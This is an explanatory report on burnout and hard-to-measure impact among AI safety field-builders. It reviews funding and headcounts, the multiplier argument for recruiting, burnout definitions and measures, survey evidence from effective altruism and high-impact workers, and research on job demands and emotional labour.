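# Burnout and hard-to-measure impact in AI safety field-building

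## What is AI safety field-building, and what counts as burnout?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Some people in the field study and test AI models, and others work on the laws and company policies that govern those models.

Field-building is work that increases the number of people working on AI safety, their skills or their connections to each other. A field-builder looks for someone who might do good research or policy work, teaches them enough to begin, introduces them to others in the field and sometimes covers their living costs while they try it out. Funders often call this capacity-building. The research, engineering and policy work itself is called direct work. The two overlap. For example, a senior researcher who mentors a student for a summer may do both.

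A good part of AI safety field-building grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Before 2023, many newcomers to AI safety came through effective altruism groups, books and conferences, but people now more often come across it directly. Much of the evidence on strain and results still concerns effective altruism's community builders, the paid and unpaid people who run its groups, events and courses.

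### The jobs

University organisers are usually students. The Harvard AI Safety Team, for instance, has run an introductory reading group and held retreats where students meet working researchers. City organisers do much the same for people who already have jobs.

Other field-builders manage courses or fellowships. A fellowship is a funded programme, usually a few months long, in which people do mentored AI safety work before they look for a job. Pivotal runs a typical one in London, which lasts nine weeks and has about 25 fellows. Each fellow has an outside mentor and meets weekly with a research manager to discuss the project's scope, anything blocking it, and the fellow's career.

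Event organisers run conferences, workshops and retreats. Career advisers, such as those at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, talk with people one-on-one about what they should do next. Members go to a community-health contact with a complaint of harassment, a falling-out or worry about a friend in crisis. Grantmakers decide which of these people and projects to fund, and turn others down. Small organisations combine these jobs. Kairos, one of the better-known field-building groups, runs a remote mentorship programme called SPAR, advises and funds university groups, and holds workshops.

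### How big it is

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its capacity-building team of 11, about a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking staff, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Recipients include MATS, the largest research fellowship; BlueDot Impact, which runs courses; and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers from mid-2026, puts Coefficient's AI safety giving at roughly $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. It puts total AI safety giving by Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder in 2025, at $60 million. Dividing $150 million by $400 million would not give a reliable figure for field-building's share of Coefficient's AI safety giving, because the $400 million counts only published grants and the capacity-building team also covers some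 catastrophic risks other than AI.

Head counts of field-builders are less precise. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found 489 full-time equivalents at 45 non-technical AI safety organisations, but that includes governance work, so only some of them are field-builders. Kairos and Constellation estimate that a few hundred people work in non-research roles of all kinds, compared with a few thousand researchers.

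The same two organisations first published the estimate, which others now repeat, that research fellowships will have 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. They published it in spring 2026, when they announced their own training programme. They combined public and private information about 20 named fellowships and extrapolated from actual numbers through late 2024, so the projection rests on fairly old data from a field that was changing fast. It also counts places, and one person can fill several. In a dataset of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, about a fifth had done another fellowship at some point. On the other hand, the 20 fellowships do not include newer programmes, such as the safety fellowship that OpenAI scheduled from September 2026 to February 2027. The estimate is good enough to show that fellowships now offer thousands of places a year. MATS puts the cost of each additional fellow at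 $40,800.

Very few fellowship places are for training field-builders. Kairos and Constellation counted about seven fellowships for non-research work of any sort, with around 300 fellows in total, and estimated that existing routes put only five to ten generalist field-builders into jobs each year. They had a reason to stress the gap, because they were making the case for their own Generator Residency, a summer programme for 15 to 30 such generalists. But MATS seems to have seen the gap too, as it added a Founding & Field-Building track for its autumn 2026 fellowship.

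### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, gives the usual argument for why someone who cares about AI safety would spend a career on other people's careers. With the same small amount of time, you could do a little direct work yourself or get an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of their life. The second option probably does more good, because it adds a whole career.

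Let *V* be the value of one career of direct work, and let *f* be the share of your own career that you spend persuading your friend. If you succeed and then go back to your own work, the two of you produce (1 − *f*)*V* + *V*, or (2 − *f*)*V*. If *f* is 5 per cent, that comes to 1.95*V*, compared with the *V* you would have produced alone. This is why Bergal speaks of multiplying one's impact by almost two.

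Bergal calls this the naive case and says it depends on two premises. One concerns how good your own direct work would have been. This hardly matters in the story of the friend, because you give up so little of that work. A full-time field-builder gives up all of it, and does more good than they would have done directly only if they bring in more than one person of equal ability who would not have come anyway. Someone whose research would have been worth five times that of a typical entrant needs to bring in more than five such entrants.

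Bergal acknowledges having no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, but thinks many of the people the larger research and policy organisations are now hiring could found a capacity-building organisation, or join one early, and would have more impact if they did. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research nonprofit Redwood Research, is unsure how many of them could do this, but thinks those who could should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that people undervalue the work, and would like researchers to do more of it alongside their research. This last suggestion is slightly at odds with Bergal's argument, in which Bergal starts by assuming that people must choose between the two.

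The other premise is that equally talented people are reasonably easy to persuade. Bergal has more evidence for this one, chiefly Coefficient's surveys of what had influenced people's careers, along with individual stories that Bergal describes as partly cherry-picked. The gain depends heavily on the friend being equally talented, and it halves if the friend turns out to be half as productive. If the friend was going to enter the field next year regardless, most of the gain disappears.

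A further assumption is that one more career of direct work is equally valuable however many people the field already has. Kairos and Constellation doubt this because they think additional researchers bring smaller returns than they used to, especially outside the top tenth, and that the field has a greater shortage of people who can run things. If they are right, the multiplier still works for a recruit who goes on to run an organisation, but less well for the typical fellow who wants to be a researcher.

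Recruitment can also do harm. Field-builders may misrepresent the ideas to a wide audience, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to someone who makes the field worse. Bergal accepts all of these, and cites as a substantial negative the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and effective altruism donor later convicted of fraud. Bergal's best guess is that the good has clearly outweighed the harm. This is a funder's view of the work it funds, and reasonable people in the field disagree.

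### What burnout is

In everyday speech burnout can mean anything from a bad month to a breakdown. Research has a narrower meaning for it, which goes back largely to the psychologist Christina Maslach. Maslach and Leiter (2016), in *Understanding the burnout experience*, define it as a psychological syndrome that emerges as a prolonged response to chronic interpersonal stressors on the job. It has three dimensions:

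- **Exhaustion**: loss of energy, depletion, fatigue. A group organiser cannot face one more conversation with a newcomer.
- **Cynicism**: irritability, loss of idealism and withdrawal from the job or the people in it. A fellowship manager starts to see applicants as a queue to get through.
- **Inefficacy**: a sense of achieving little, with low morale and trouble coping. A career adviser comes to believe that none of those calls made any difference.

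Early burnout researchers studied nurses, social workers and others in caring jobs, and called the second dimension depersonalization, meaning a callous or detached attitude towards clients. Researchers broadened it to cynicism when they adapted the idea to other occupations.

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted much the same three dimensions in ICD-11, the current revision of its International Classification of Diseases, which describes burnout as a result of "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) states that burnout is not a medical condition. ICD-11 lists it in a chapter on reasons for contacting health services that are not themselves illnesses. WHO has since changed the third dimension from "reduced professional efficacy" in 2019 to "a sense of ineffectiveness and lack of accomplishment" in the January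 2025 version, which Find-A-Code's *QD85 Burnout* (2025) reproduces. The new wording describes how people feel, so someone can meet it while doing their job well.

WHO also restricts the term to work. It makes sense here to count volunteer organising, such as an unpaid student running a university group, as work, because it has duties, deadlines and people who depend on the organiser. According to *When work interferes with life*, the concept of burnout itself first emerged in the 1970s from research on exhaustion among volunteer workers in the United States.

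### What burnout is not

Ordinary tiredness is the easiest condition to distinguish from burnout, because it goes away with rest and doesn't change a person's attitude to the job. Mind Garden, which publishes the standard burnout questionnaire, also distinguishes burnout from starting the workday tired. It describes people with burnout as chronically tired, cynical and discouraged at the same time.

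An anxiety disorder involves excessive fear or worry that interferes with life in general, and ICD-11 excludes it from the burnout entry, along with mood disorders such as depression. The distinction is somewhat harder to draw in AI safety, because a person may be frightened of AI itself. They can still feel that fear at home and lose sleep over it, and they would in any job, so it isn't burnout, although a person can have both.

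Depression is hard to separate from burnout. ICD-11 requires at least five of ten symptoms, including low mood, loss of interest, hopelessness, disturbed sleep and thoughts of suicide, for most of the day, nearly every day, over at least two weeks. Depression affects every part of life, while burnout by definition concerns work, but in practice the two often occur together. Baka, Prusik and Grala (2025), in *Burnout or Depression?*, surveyed a random sample of about 9,800 Polish police officers and found a correlation of 0.56 between exhaustion and depression, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means the two measures share about 31 per cent of their variation (0.56 squared). A model that treated them as separate fitted the answers better than one that merged them. Koutsimani, Montgomery and Georganta (2019), in *The Relationship Between Burnout, Depression, and Anxiety*,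 pooled 67 earlier studies and found a similar correlation of 0.51. One weakness of the police study is that its two components of burnout, exhaustion and disengagement, were almost impossible to tell apart statistically.

Renzo Bianchi and Irvin Schonfeld think the whole category of burnout is a mistake. In *Examining the evidence base for burnout* (2023), they point out that exhaustion is usually more closely associated with depressive symptoms than with cynicism or inefficacy, which is strange if exhaustion, cynicism and inefficacy form a single syndrome. A meta-analysis by Bianchi and others, covering 14 samples and more than 12,000 people, found a correlation of 0.80 between exhaustion and depressive symptoms. Bianchi and Schonfeld add that job stressors predict burnout only weakly, and they want the WHO to delete its entry for burnout. They worry that people who say they are burned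 out may have untreated depression. Even if the rest of their argument is wrong, a field-builder who feels hopeless both at work and outside it should see a doctor about depression.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually measure burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI). The original version, for people in caring jobs, has 22 statements, and the general version has 16. Respondents rate how often each statement applies to them, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). One statement in the general version is "I doubt the significance of my work." The MBI scores each dimension separately and gives no overall burnout score.

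Nor is there a valid line above which a person is burned out. Older editions of the manual did print cut-offs, and researchers used them widely. In the *Nationwide Survey of Work Environment, Work-Life Balance and Burnout among Psychiatrists*, a Japanese study from 2011, 27 points or more on the nine exhaustion statements counted as high, which works out at an average answer of 3, the middle of the scale. But the publishers had obtained those cut-offs by splitting a reference population into thirds. Maslach, Jackson and colleagues, in *Maslach Burnout Inventory™ (MBI)*, now call them a mistake, and the 2016 edition dropped them. In their place the MBI's authors suggest five profiles. For the general version, with average scores from 0 to 6, the boundaries are these:

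| Profile | Exhaustion | Cynicism | Professional efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 2.90 or less | 2.86 or less | above 4.30 |
| Ineffective | 2.90 or less | 2.86 or less | 4.30 or less |
| Overextended | above 2.90 | 2.86 or less | any |
| Disengaged | 2.90 or less | above 2.86 | any |
| Burnout | above 2.90 | above 2.86 | any |

Under this scheme, someone who is worn out by long hours but still believes in the job is overextended, and someone who has plenty of energy but doubts that they accomplish anything is ineffective. Neither has the burnout profile, although both might well say yes if simply asked in a survey whether they were burned out.

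The profiles are still relative to a reference group. The boundary for cynicism, for example, is 1.25 standard deviations above that group's average. If scores followed a bell curve, about one person in ten would cross it in any group that used its own average, however happy or miserable the group was. Maslach and colleagues say that the MBI is a research measure, not a tool for clinical diagnosis. Any percentage of people "with burnout" therefore depends heavily on the question and the threshold used.

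Field-building is emotionally demanding, and some field-builders burn out or leave. They also often cannot tell what they have achieved. An adviser who talks to a student this year may start a research career, speed one up by a few months, or have no effect, and years may pass before anyone can tell which.

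## How common is burnout among the people who do it?

Nobody knows how common burnout is among AI safety field-builders, because no survey seems to cover them separately. Figures exist for wider or neighbouring groups, such as people who work on catastrophic risks, members of the effective altruism community and former directors of animal charities. These suggest that strain is common and clinical illness much less common. None of the figures comes from a validated burnout questionnaire.

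### The 2026 survey of people in high-impact work

The most direct evidence is a survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, for an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The survey was for people working on problems that effective altruists consider very important and neglected, including existential risks (human extinction or something comparably bad) from AI and other sources, factory farming, and building the effective altruism community. Some community builders therefore probably took part, but the headline results combine all respondents.

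About 60 to 110 people answered each question, as some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted the episode in June 2026, puts the sample at about 80. Respondents were typically between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

The survey listed a number of psychological challenges and asked people which of them they faced in their work. The median respondent chose six.

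| Challenge | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Interpersonal difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% |

In addition, 52 per cent said that these challenges hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and 45 per cent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. But Greenberg reports that very few people appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. Rodriguez was surprised that so many had thought of leaving when so few were ill. Greenberg answered that people can struggle a great deal without meeting the criteria for either disorder. This seems right,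 since someone who can't stop thinking about work on a Sunday has a real problem even if they have neither disorder.

Greenberg describes the 59 per cent figure as the share with "some experience with burnout", and adds that the word can mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. Some of the people counted were probably overextended or ineffective, in the terms of the Maslach profiles, and not burned out. The share with the full burnout profile is therefore probably well below 59 per cent, although there is no way to work out how far below.

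The sample is also small. If 80 people answered the burnout question and were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 48 to 70 per cent. But the sample was not random, because people chose whether to respond. Those with psychological difficulties at work are probably more likely to answer a survey about them, which would push the figures up. The survey would also miss people who had already burned out and left their jobs, which would push the figures down. I can't say which effect is larger, but the first is the usual worry with surveys of this kind.

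Another problem is that the questions were mostly about harm. One asked how hard the work had been on people's mental health, with answers ranging from not at all to a lot. According to Rodriguez, a couple of respondents complained that they couldn't report that the work had made them feel better. They had felt hopeless about the state of the world before they started, and doing something about it had helped.

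These results come from a broader group than AI safety workers. In August 2026 Julian Hazell, who works in AI safety, published a post that used the survey as the main evidence that mental health problems are fairly common in the field. Hazell acknowledged in a footnote that the sample was broader, and that the post assumed, without checking, that the AI safety respondents looked similar. Treating the 59 per cent as the burnout rate in AI safety relies on that assumption, which may well be true. Applying it to field-builders also requires assuming that they resemble AI safety workers in general.

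### The effective altruism surveys

The EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every couple of years, has a much larger sample and a more balanced question. Respondents say whether their experiences with effective altruism's ideas and community have improved or worsened their mental health. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss (2023) report that 36.8 per cent said their mental health had improved, 36.0 per cent said it had stayed about the same, and 16.4 per cent said it had got worse, including 2.8 per cent who said it had greatly decreased.

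The results were similar in the 2024 wave, which had 2,078 respondents in all. That year, 36.9 per cent reported an improvement, 39.4 per cent no change and 14.3 per cent a decline, while the rest were unsure. In both years, more than twice as many people thought effective altruism had improved their mental health as thought it had worsened it.

This differs from Greenberg's results partly because the two surveys ask about different things. A person can feel guilty, sleep badly before every deadline and still think that finding a purpose and a group of friends has left them better off overall. The EA Survey also reaches many people who read about effective altruism and give to charity but have ordinary jobs, so they have less to gain or lose from the movement.

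The results for more engaged people support this. In 2024, 18.3 per cent of highly engaged respondents reported a decline in their mental health, compared with 8.9 per cent of the less engaged. The highly engaged were also more likely to report an improvement (39.9 per cent compared with 32.9 per cent), so the two groups' averages were almost identical. Most community builders are presumably highly engaged. If they resemble the rest of that group, nearly one in five has found effective altruism bad for their mental health, and about twice as many have found it good.

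These figures do not give a burnout rate, because the question covers ideas and friendships as well as work, and a decline in mental health could mean anxiety, depression or loneliness. It is also unclear what a normal result would be. When a reader asked for a baseline, David Moss replied that there was no obvious comparison group, because movements differ so much in who joins them. Moss suggested comparing the figures with prior expectations, and they should be somewhat reassuring to anyone who expected effective altruism to make most people miserable.

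The larger weakness is that people who have left the community are unlikely to fill in its survey. In 2022, 84.1 per cent of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and 5.1 per cent thought it unlikely. Sleegers and Moss warn that these figures are probably too optimistic for this reason. The mental-health question has the same problem, because anyone whom effective altruism had made seriously ill would have had a good reason to leave.

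### People who left

Two small studies deal with people who did leave. Ben West (2021), in *Retention in EA*, spoke to about 20 people whom colleagues at the Centre for Effective Altruism and others had recommended as knowledgeable about why people stay or go. Most of them ran local groups outside universities. West asked each of them, in a call of 30 to 60 minutes, why people leave effective altruism, and counted the reasons that came up without prompting:

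- Eleven said that people could not find a way to contribute.
- Nine mentioned a poor cultural fit, conflict with other people or disagreement about causes.
- Seven mentioned a big life event, such as a move or a new child, after which people stepped back and never returned.
- Five mentioned burnout or mental health.

The five were observers who had noticed burnout as a reason other people left, so we can't conclude that a quarter of leavers were burned out. Observers may also miss burnout, because an exhausted organiser may find it easier to tell friends about a new job in another city. Several interviewees said that people rarely leave for a single reason, so burnout could have made some of the other departures more likely without being the reason anyone remembered.

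In a comment on West's post, Moss pointed to the 2019 EA Survey, which had asked respondents why highly engaged people they knew had left. It received 178 responses to that question, a far larger sample than West's, but the question offered a fixed list of reasons. Moss thought the list was incomplete and unclear, and would have preferred a new survey with options based on West's interviews. Another question asked what kept people from being more involved, and many respondents wrote in personal issues or being too busy, which were not listed. Moss thought more people would have chosen these if they had been options.

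The other study is *Why Did You Quit?* by Faunalytics, an organisation that does research for animal advocates. It covers 16 former executive directors of animal advocacy organisations who had left their posts in the previous five years. Ten said that being "burnt out or too tired to continue" had substantially influenced their decision to leave. Seven cited a feeling that they were not making a difference, and six cited a lack of support from the board. Respondents could choose as many reasons as they liked.

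Directors of small charities raise money, manage people and run operations, much like the head of a small field-building fellowship, and they often work for a cause they find distressing. Their second most common reason for leaving was a sense of achieving little, which is the third dimension of burnout but may also result from work whose results are hard to see. The study cannot show how common burnout is among directors, because it includes nobody who stayed. It would have found the same ten people whether the movement had 20 directors or 2,000. The answer those ten chose also combines burnout with ordinary tiredness.

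Founders differed greatly from the directors who came after them, which the averages don't show. Faunalytics found that founders most often left because of burnout. Among the others, 60 per cent said that their board had not supported them enough, and half said that they had experienced harassment or discrimination from someone in the organisation. No founder reported either. These percentages imply only six founders and ten others, so one more person in either group could shift them noticeably. Still, some of these directors had a bad board, so caring too much and wearing themselves out doesn't explain every departure.

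### Reports from the AI Security Institute

The best-known recent report of distress in AI safety concerns people who do direct work. On 22 September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several staff at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, had taken leave or received professional counselling for psychological difficulties. 이 (2026) summarised the report in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (roughly, "Are we making a monster?"). Four people with knowledge of the matter linked the problems to intense rounds of testing before model releases, and to how fast the technology was improving and spreading. The summary's headline also refers to AI developers taking sick leave and quitting.

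Sick leave is in one respect better evidence than a survey answer, because employees give something up to take it. But "several" people out of an unstated number is not a rate, and any sizeable organisation will have some staff on mental health leave at any given time. Judging whether the institute is unusual would require comparing its sickness absence with that of other parts of the civil service, or with its own record from a quieter year. Even then, the result would be weak evidence about field-builders, because someone who runs a university reading group, for example, may worry about the same models but doesn't have to finish testing one before its release date.

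### Is this any worse than academia?

The discussion under Hazell's post was mostly about whether the survey figures are unusual. One commenter compared them with figures for early-career academics, another group of ambitious young people who work long hours and compete for status. The commenter had asked a chatbot to find the academic figures, so the comparison is rough at best.

| Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
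|---|---|
| 68% had difficulty switching off from work | 49% of PhD students said their university had a long-hours culture |
| 60% had imposter syndrome | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| 54% had anxiety or worry about their work | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety |
| 32% felt lonely or isolated | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
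| 29% felt hopeless or depressed | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over their mental health at work |

The commenter concluded that AI safety may have reproduced a familiar kind of high-pressure workplace. The commenter also saw reason to be suspicious of the idea that people in the field suffer because their work is so important, since that explanation is flattering and they might prefer to believe it.

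The two columns look similar mainly because the table puts different questions side by side. Students who reported a long-hours culture were describing their university, and may not have worked long hours themselves. In the anxiety row, Greenberg's figure counts any worry about work, while the academic figure counts only symptoms severe enough to matter clinically, which makes academics look much better off. On the stricter standard academics may be worse off, as Greenberg found very few people with a clinical disorder, while about a quarter of PhD students had significant symptoms of depression. The last row also suggests that academics may be worse off, because the postdocs had considered leaving altogether, while Greenberg's 45 per cent includes people who had only thought about cutting back.

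There is no good evidence here that people in high-impact work are worse off than young academics. The figures don't show that the two groups are equally badly off either, because the groups weren't given the same questionnaire.

Another commenter objected that academia was the wrong comparison. Academics are notoriously unhappy, this person argued, because of low pay, too many PhDs and no job security. AI safety, in their view, is relatively well funded and does not have these problems, so if people in the field are equally distressed, the cause must be something else, probably the work itself.

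This argument depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and Bene replied that for much of the workforce they are not. Many people in the field live from one short fellowship or grant to the next. MATS accepted about 15 per cent of applicants in 2024 and more recently between 4 and 7 per cent. When the programme followed up one group of 18 alumni five months after their funded extensions ended, six were doing independent research and three were unemployed. A fellowship may last nine weeks, whereas a postdoc's contract tends to last for years. Bene conceded that some fellowships pay well, and that none of this shows the subject matter to be harmless.

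Bene has the stronger argument, at least for junior researchers, because the objection depends on AI safety lacking the ordinary causes of stress, and it plainly has some of them. It is less clear how far the argument extends to field-builders. A manager at an established fellowship may have a permanent contract and a good salary, while a student organiser may have neither, and no published figures show how many field-builders are in each position. Similar rates of distress in two occupations would also not show what it is about the work that wears people down, because the causes could still be different.

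### The estimate of lost output

Hazell also asked an AI model, Fable 5, to estimate how much productivity AI safety loses to mental health problems. The estimate was 6 to 7 per cent of the workforce's total output, with an 80 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 13 per cent. Hazell had only skimmed the model's report, but thought the conclusion fairly reasonable and guessed that the real loss was larger.

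In Greenberg's survey, 52 per cent said that psychological challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. If those people account for the whole of the estimated 6.5 per cent loss, each of them loses 12.5 per cent of their output on average (6.5 divided by 0.52), or about five hours in a 40-hour week. Five hours is believable, but so are two and eight, because nobody knows how many hours a person has in mind when they say "moderately". The confidence interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is, and it would be a mistake to quote the estimate as a finding.

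Hazell's figure may also overstate how much output better support could recover, even if it is right about how much people lose on their bad days. One commenter pointed out that the belief that makes people anxious, that the stakes are enormous and too few people are working on the problem, also makes them change careers and work hard. If nobody in the field felt any strain, people might do less.

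Hazell then guessed, using self-described "fake math", that the field should be willing to pay at least millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, for something that reduced the loss by one percentage point. The estimate depends mostly on how much the field now spends. Coefficient Giving alone may give around $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and one per cent of that is $10 million. This is a fair reason to fund a proper study of the problem, but it doesn't show whether any particular remedy would achieve that reduction.

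### What a good survey would need

A useful survey would start with a list of the people it is meant to describe. This should be feasible for paid AI safety field-builders, because there are probably a few hundred at most. If there were 300, about 170 randomly chosen respondents would give a margin of error of five percentage points, and about 75 would give ten. Most of those approached would have to reply, however, or the survey would have the same self-selection problem as Greenberg's. Presenting it as a survey about working conditions in general would help, because contented people would then have a reason to answer too. Unpaid student organisers would need a separate list, which university groups and their funders could probably put together.

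The survey should record what each person does. Career advisers listen to other people's worries, grantmakers turn applicants down and event organisers work to deadlines, so an average across all of them could hide a serious problem in one role. But so few people hold each role that a job title and a city might be enough to identify someone. The results would therefore have to combine small groups. The organisation that collects the answers should not fund the respondents, because few people would want to tell their main funder that they can no longer face their work.

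The obvious measure of burnout itself is the general version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory, with the average score on each dimension published alongside any percentages. Researchers could then compare field-builders with people in other occupations who have answered the same 16 statements. Giving the questionnaire to AI safety researchers at the same time would be even better, because it would show whether field-building is harder on people than direct work. It would also be easy to add a question on whether the job has improved or harmed people's mental health.

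A single survey would still miss people who had already left. The simplest solution is to survey the same people again a year later, including those who have changed jobs, and see whether the ones who scored high on exhaustion or cynicism were more likely to leave. Not all of this may need to be built from scratch. As Bene notes, 80,000 Hours has been collecting something like a census of people in AI safety careers since 2024, and a few questions about burnout could go out with it.

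## What in this work wears people down?

The job demands-resources model is one of the most widely used explanations of burnout across occupations. The psychologists Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues set it out in *The job demands-resources model of burnout* (2001).

### Demands and resources

The model divides working conditions into two categories. Job demands are the parts of a job that take a lot of effort and can have a physical or psychological cost, such as a heavy workload or contact with people in distress. Job resources are the parts that give people energy and help them reach their goals, such as a supportive manager or a say in decisions. The model then makes three claims:

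1. High demands use up energy, and if they stay high the person becomes exhausted.
2. Missing resources make it harder to meet the demands or achieve anything. The person withdraws from the job, partly to protect the energy they have left. The model's term for this is disengagement, which is close to what Maslach calls cynicism.
3. Resources soften the effect of demands, so the same workload exhausts people less when they have help with it.

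Suppose a fellowship manager has two weeks to read 400 applications. That demand would tire anyone. If a colleague shares the reading and the director has set clear criteria, the manager will probably be tired for those two weeks and then recover. Without that help, they may also stop caring who gets in.

The 2001 study covered 374 people in human services, industry and transport. In all three groups, high demands were mainly associated with exhaustion, and a lack of resources with disengagement. The researchers used observers' ratings of working conditions as well as the workers' own, which matters because an exhausted person may describe any job as demanding. Part of the evidence for the third claim is *Job Resources Buffer the Impact of Job Demands on Burnout* (Bakker, Demerouti and Euwema, 2005), which surveyed 1,012 employees of a large higher education institute and found that several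 resources weakened the effect of several demands on burnout.

Job resources may also distinguish a burned-out field-builder from one who is only tired. *Revitalising burnout research* (Demerouti and Bakker, 2025) describes a study that tried to identify burned-out employees using only their job demands and resources. It correctly classified more than half of them, and resources were especially useful for telling them apart from employees who were exhausted but not burned out.

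Burnout also makes jobs more stressful. Guthier, Dormann and Voelkle, in *Reciprocal Effects between Job Stressors and Burnout*, combined 48 studies that followed 26,319 people over time. Job stressors had a small effect on later burnout, and burnout had a larger effect on later stressors. An exhausted organiser might let emails pile up, or the same inbox might look worse to them. Few of the studies measured stressors objectively, so it is hard to tell which happens more. The effect of burnout on stressors also depended on how much control and support people had at work.

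Demerouti and Bakker accept that following people over time cannot prove what causes burnout. Proving it would take experiments that change people's demands or resources, and such experiments are rare. The model is still a good way to find out what might be wrong with a job, but fixing any one thing is not guaranteed to prevent burnout.

### Showing feelings and having them

Field-builders spend much of their time with people, which makes many of the job's demands emotional. The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild introduced the term emotional labour in her 1983 book *The Managed Heart*. In a Scientific American interview, *Emotional Labor Is a Store Clerk Confronting a Maskless Customer*, she defines it as the work of evoking or suppressing feelings to do a paid job. Some airlines expected flight attendants to be "nicer than natural", while some debt collection agencies wanted their staff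 to be nastier than natural.

People can show a feeling they don't have, which is called surface acting, or try to feel it, which is called deep acting. A career adviser on the sixth call of the day is surface acting if they fake interest in a student's plans, and deep acting if they remember being just as lost at 20 and become interested as a result.

Surface acting is much more strongly linked to poor well-being than deep acting is. *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011) pooled 95 studies and found that surface acting and a mismatch between the feelings a job required and those people had were each correlated with poor well-being, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.48. Deep acting was only weakly related to poor well-being and was associated with greater customer satisfaction. Humphrey (2023), in *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, pooled 175 studies and also concluded that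 emotional labour can harm or benefit employees, depending on which kind of acting they do.

Studies disagree on whether deep acting, or trying to feel the emotions a job calls for, helps workers, so they don't justify telling field-builders to try harder at it. *The Complexity of Deep Acting* (Singh, Repchuck and Monaghan, 2025) surveyed 854 mental health and library workers in Ontario in 2021 and found that deep acting gave no protection. Among people whose jobs required them to hide a lot of negative feelings, it was associated with worse mental health. *The impact of emotional labor on emotional exhaustion of social workers*, however, found that deep acting was associated with less exhaustion. Both studies found that surface acting, or faking the emotions, was associated with feeling worse. Exhaustion may partly cause the surface acting, since someone who is already exhausted may only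 have the energy to fake.

The Ontario result is relevant to field-building because so much of the work involves hiding negative feelings. A grantmaker can't show irritation at an angry applicant, and an organiser running a first meeting tries not to look frightened. Hochschild calls the effort of putting one's own worries aside to concentrate on a task "bracketing", and gives the example of a nurse whose mother has developed a bad cough. A career adviser who is frightened of AI has to do this when a student says that thinking about AI keeps them awake. This may be harder than most bracketing, because the student is describing what the adviser is trying to put aside.

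Hochschild uses another term, emotion work, for managing feelings among friends and family without pay. The distinction doesn't fit student organisers very well, because when one of them comforts a friend after a reading group, it is hard to say whether they are doing it as an organiser or as a friend.

### The strains of particular roles

No study seems to have measured these demands among field-builders, but researchers have measured similar ones in other occupations. *Holistic Assessment of Factors Associated with Exhaustion, the Main Symptom of Burnout* (2022) combined 65 studies that followed workers, many of them nurses, teachers and social service staff, for four months to ten years. The table gives the correlation between some working conditions and later exhaustion, with an example of what each might look like in field-building.

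| Working condition | Correlation with later exhaustion | Possible example in field-building |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.38 | Running a retreat during exams |
| Conflict between work and family | 0.36 | Events every evening and weekend |
| Lack of reward | 0.35 | Introducing two people and getting no credit for what they do |
| Conflict with other people | 0.30 | Mediating between two friends |
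| Lack of support from coworkers | 0.27 | Handling a complaint in confidence |
| Stressful interactions with patients or students | 0.22 | Listening to people frightened by AI |
| Lack of control | 0.17 | Depending on a funder's timetable |
| Job insecurity | 0.16 | Living on a short grant |

These correlations are all weak by the usual standards of psychology. Even workload accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in exhaustion (0.38 squared). The review concluded that the evidence doesn't point to any clear target for preventing burnout. So one bad feature of field-building probably doesn't explain most of the strain, although several together could still make a job miserable.

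Turning people down is a routine part of running a fellowship. MATS has recently accepted 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, which means its staff reject between 13 and 24 people for each one they accept. In a small field, they may well meet some of the people they rejected at the next conference. In a personal account, someone who has hosted a weekly house dinner for several years describes a milder version of the problem. While talking to guests, the host sometimes notices that they are assessing them for membership, admission or a grant. The host doesn't enjoy this and suspects that guests may find it stressful too.

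Community-health contacts have to keep complaints confidential. Someone who has just heard a complaint of harassment can't tell their friends why they had a bad day, and may have to be polite to the accused person at a party that weekend. Confidentiality is necessary, but it takes away some of the support that would make the job easier. Mediating between friends is also hard, because whatever the mediator decides may end a friendship.

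Being available to everyone is tiring even when nobody is upset. The dinner host now knows too many people to keep track of. They try to remember everyone's name, face and circumstances, often fail, and feel vaguely bad about it.

The same host complains that organisers get little of the value they create. Two startup founders met their cofounders at these dinners, and both companies were later valued at more than $20 million. As thanks, the companies offered to cover the cost of some events, perhaps a few hundred dollars. The host also thinks of community building as a low-status, backstage job and hesitates to call themselves a community builder. This account is about hosting in general, not AI safety, but a field-builder who introduces a student to a future mentor is in much the same position.

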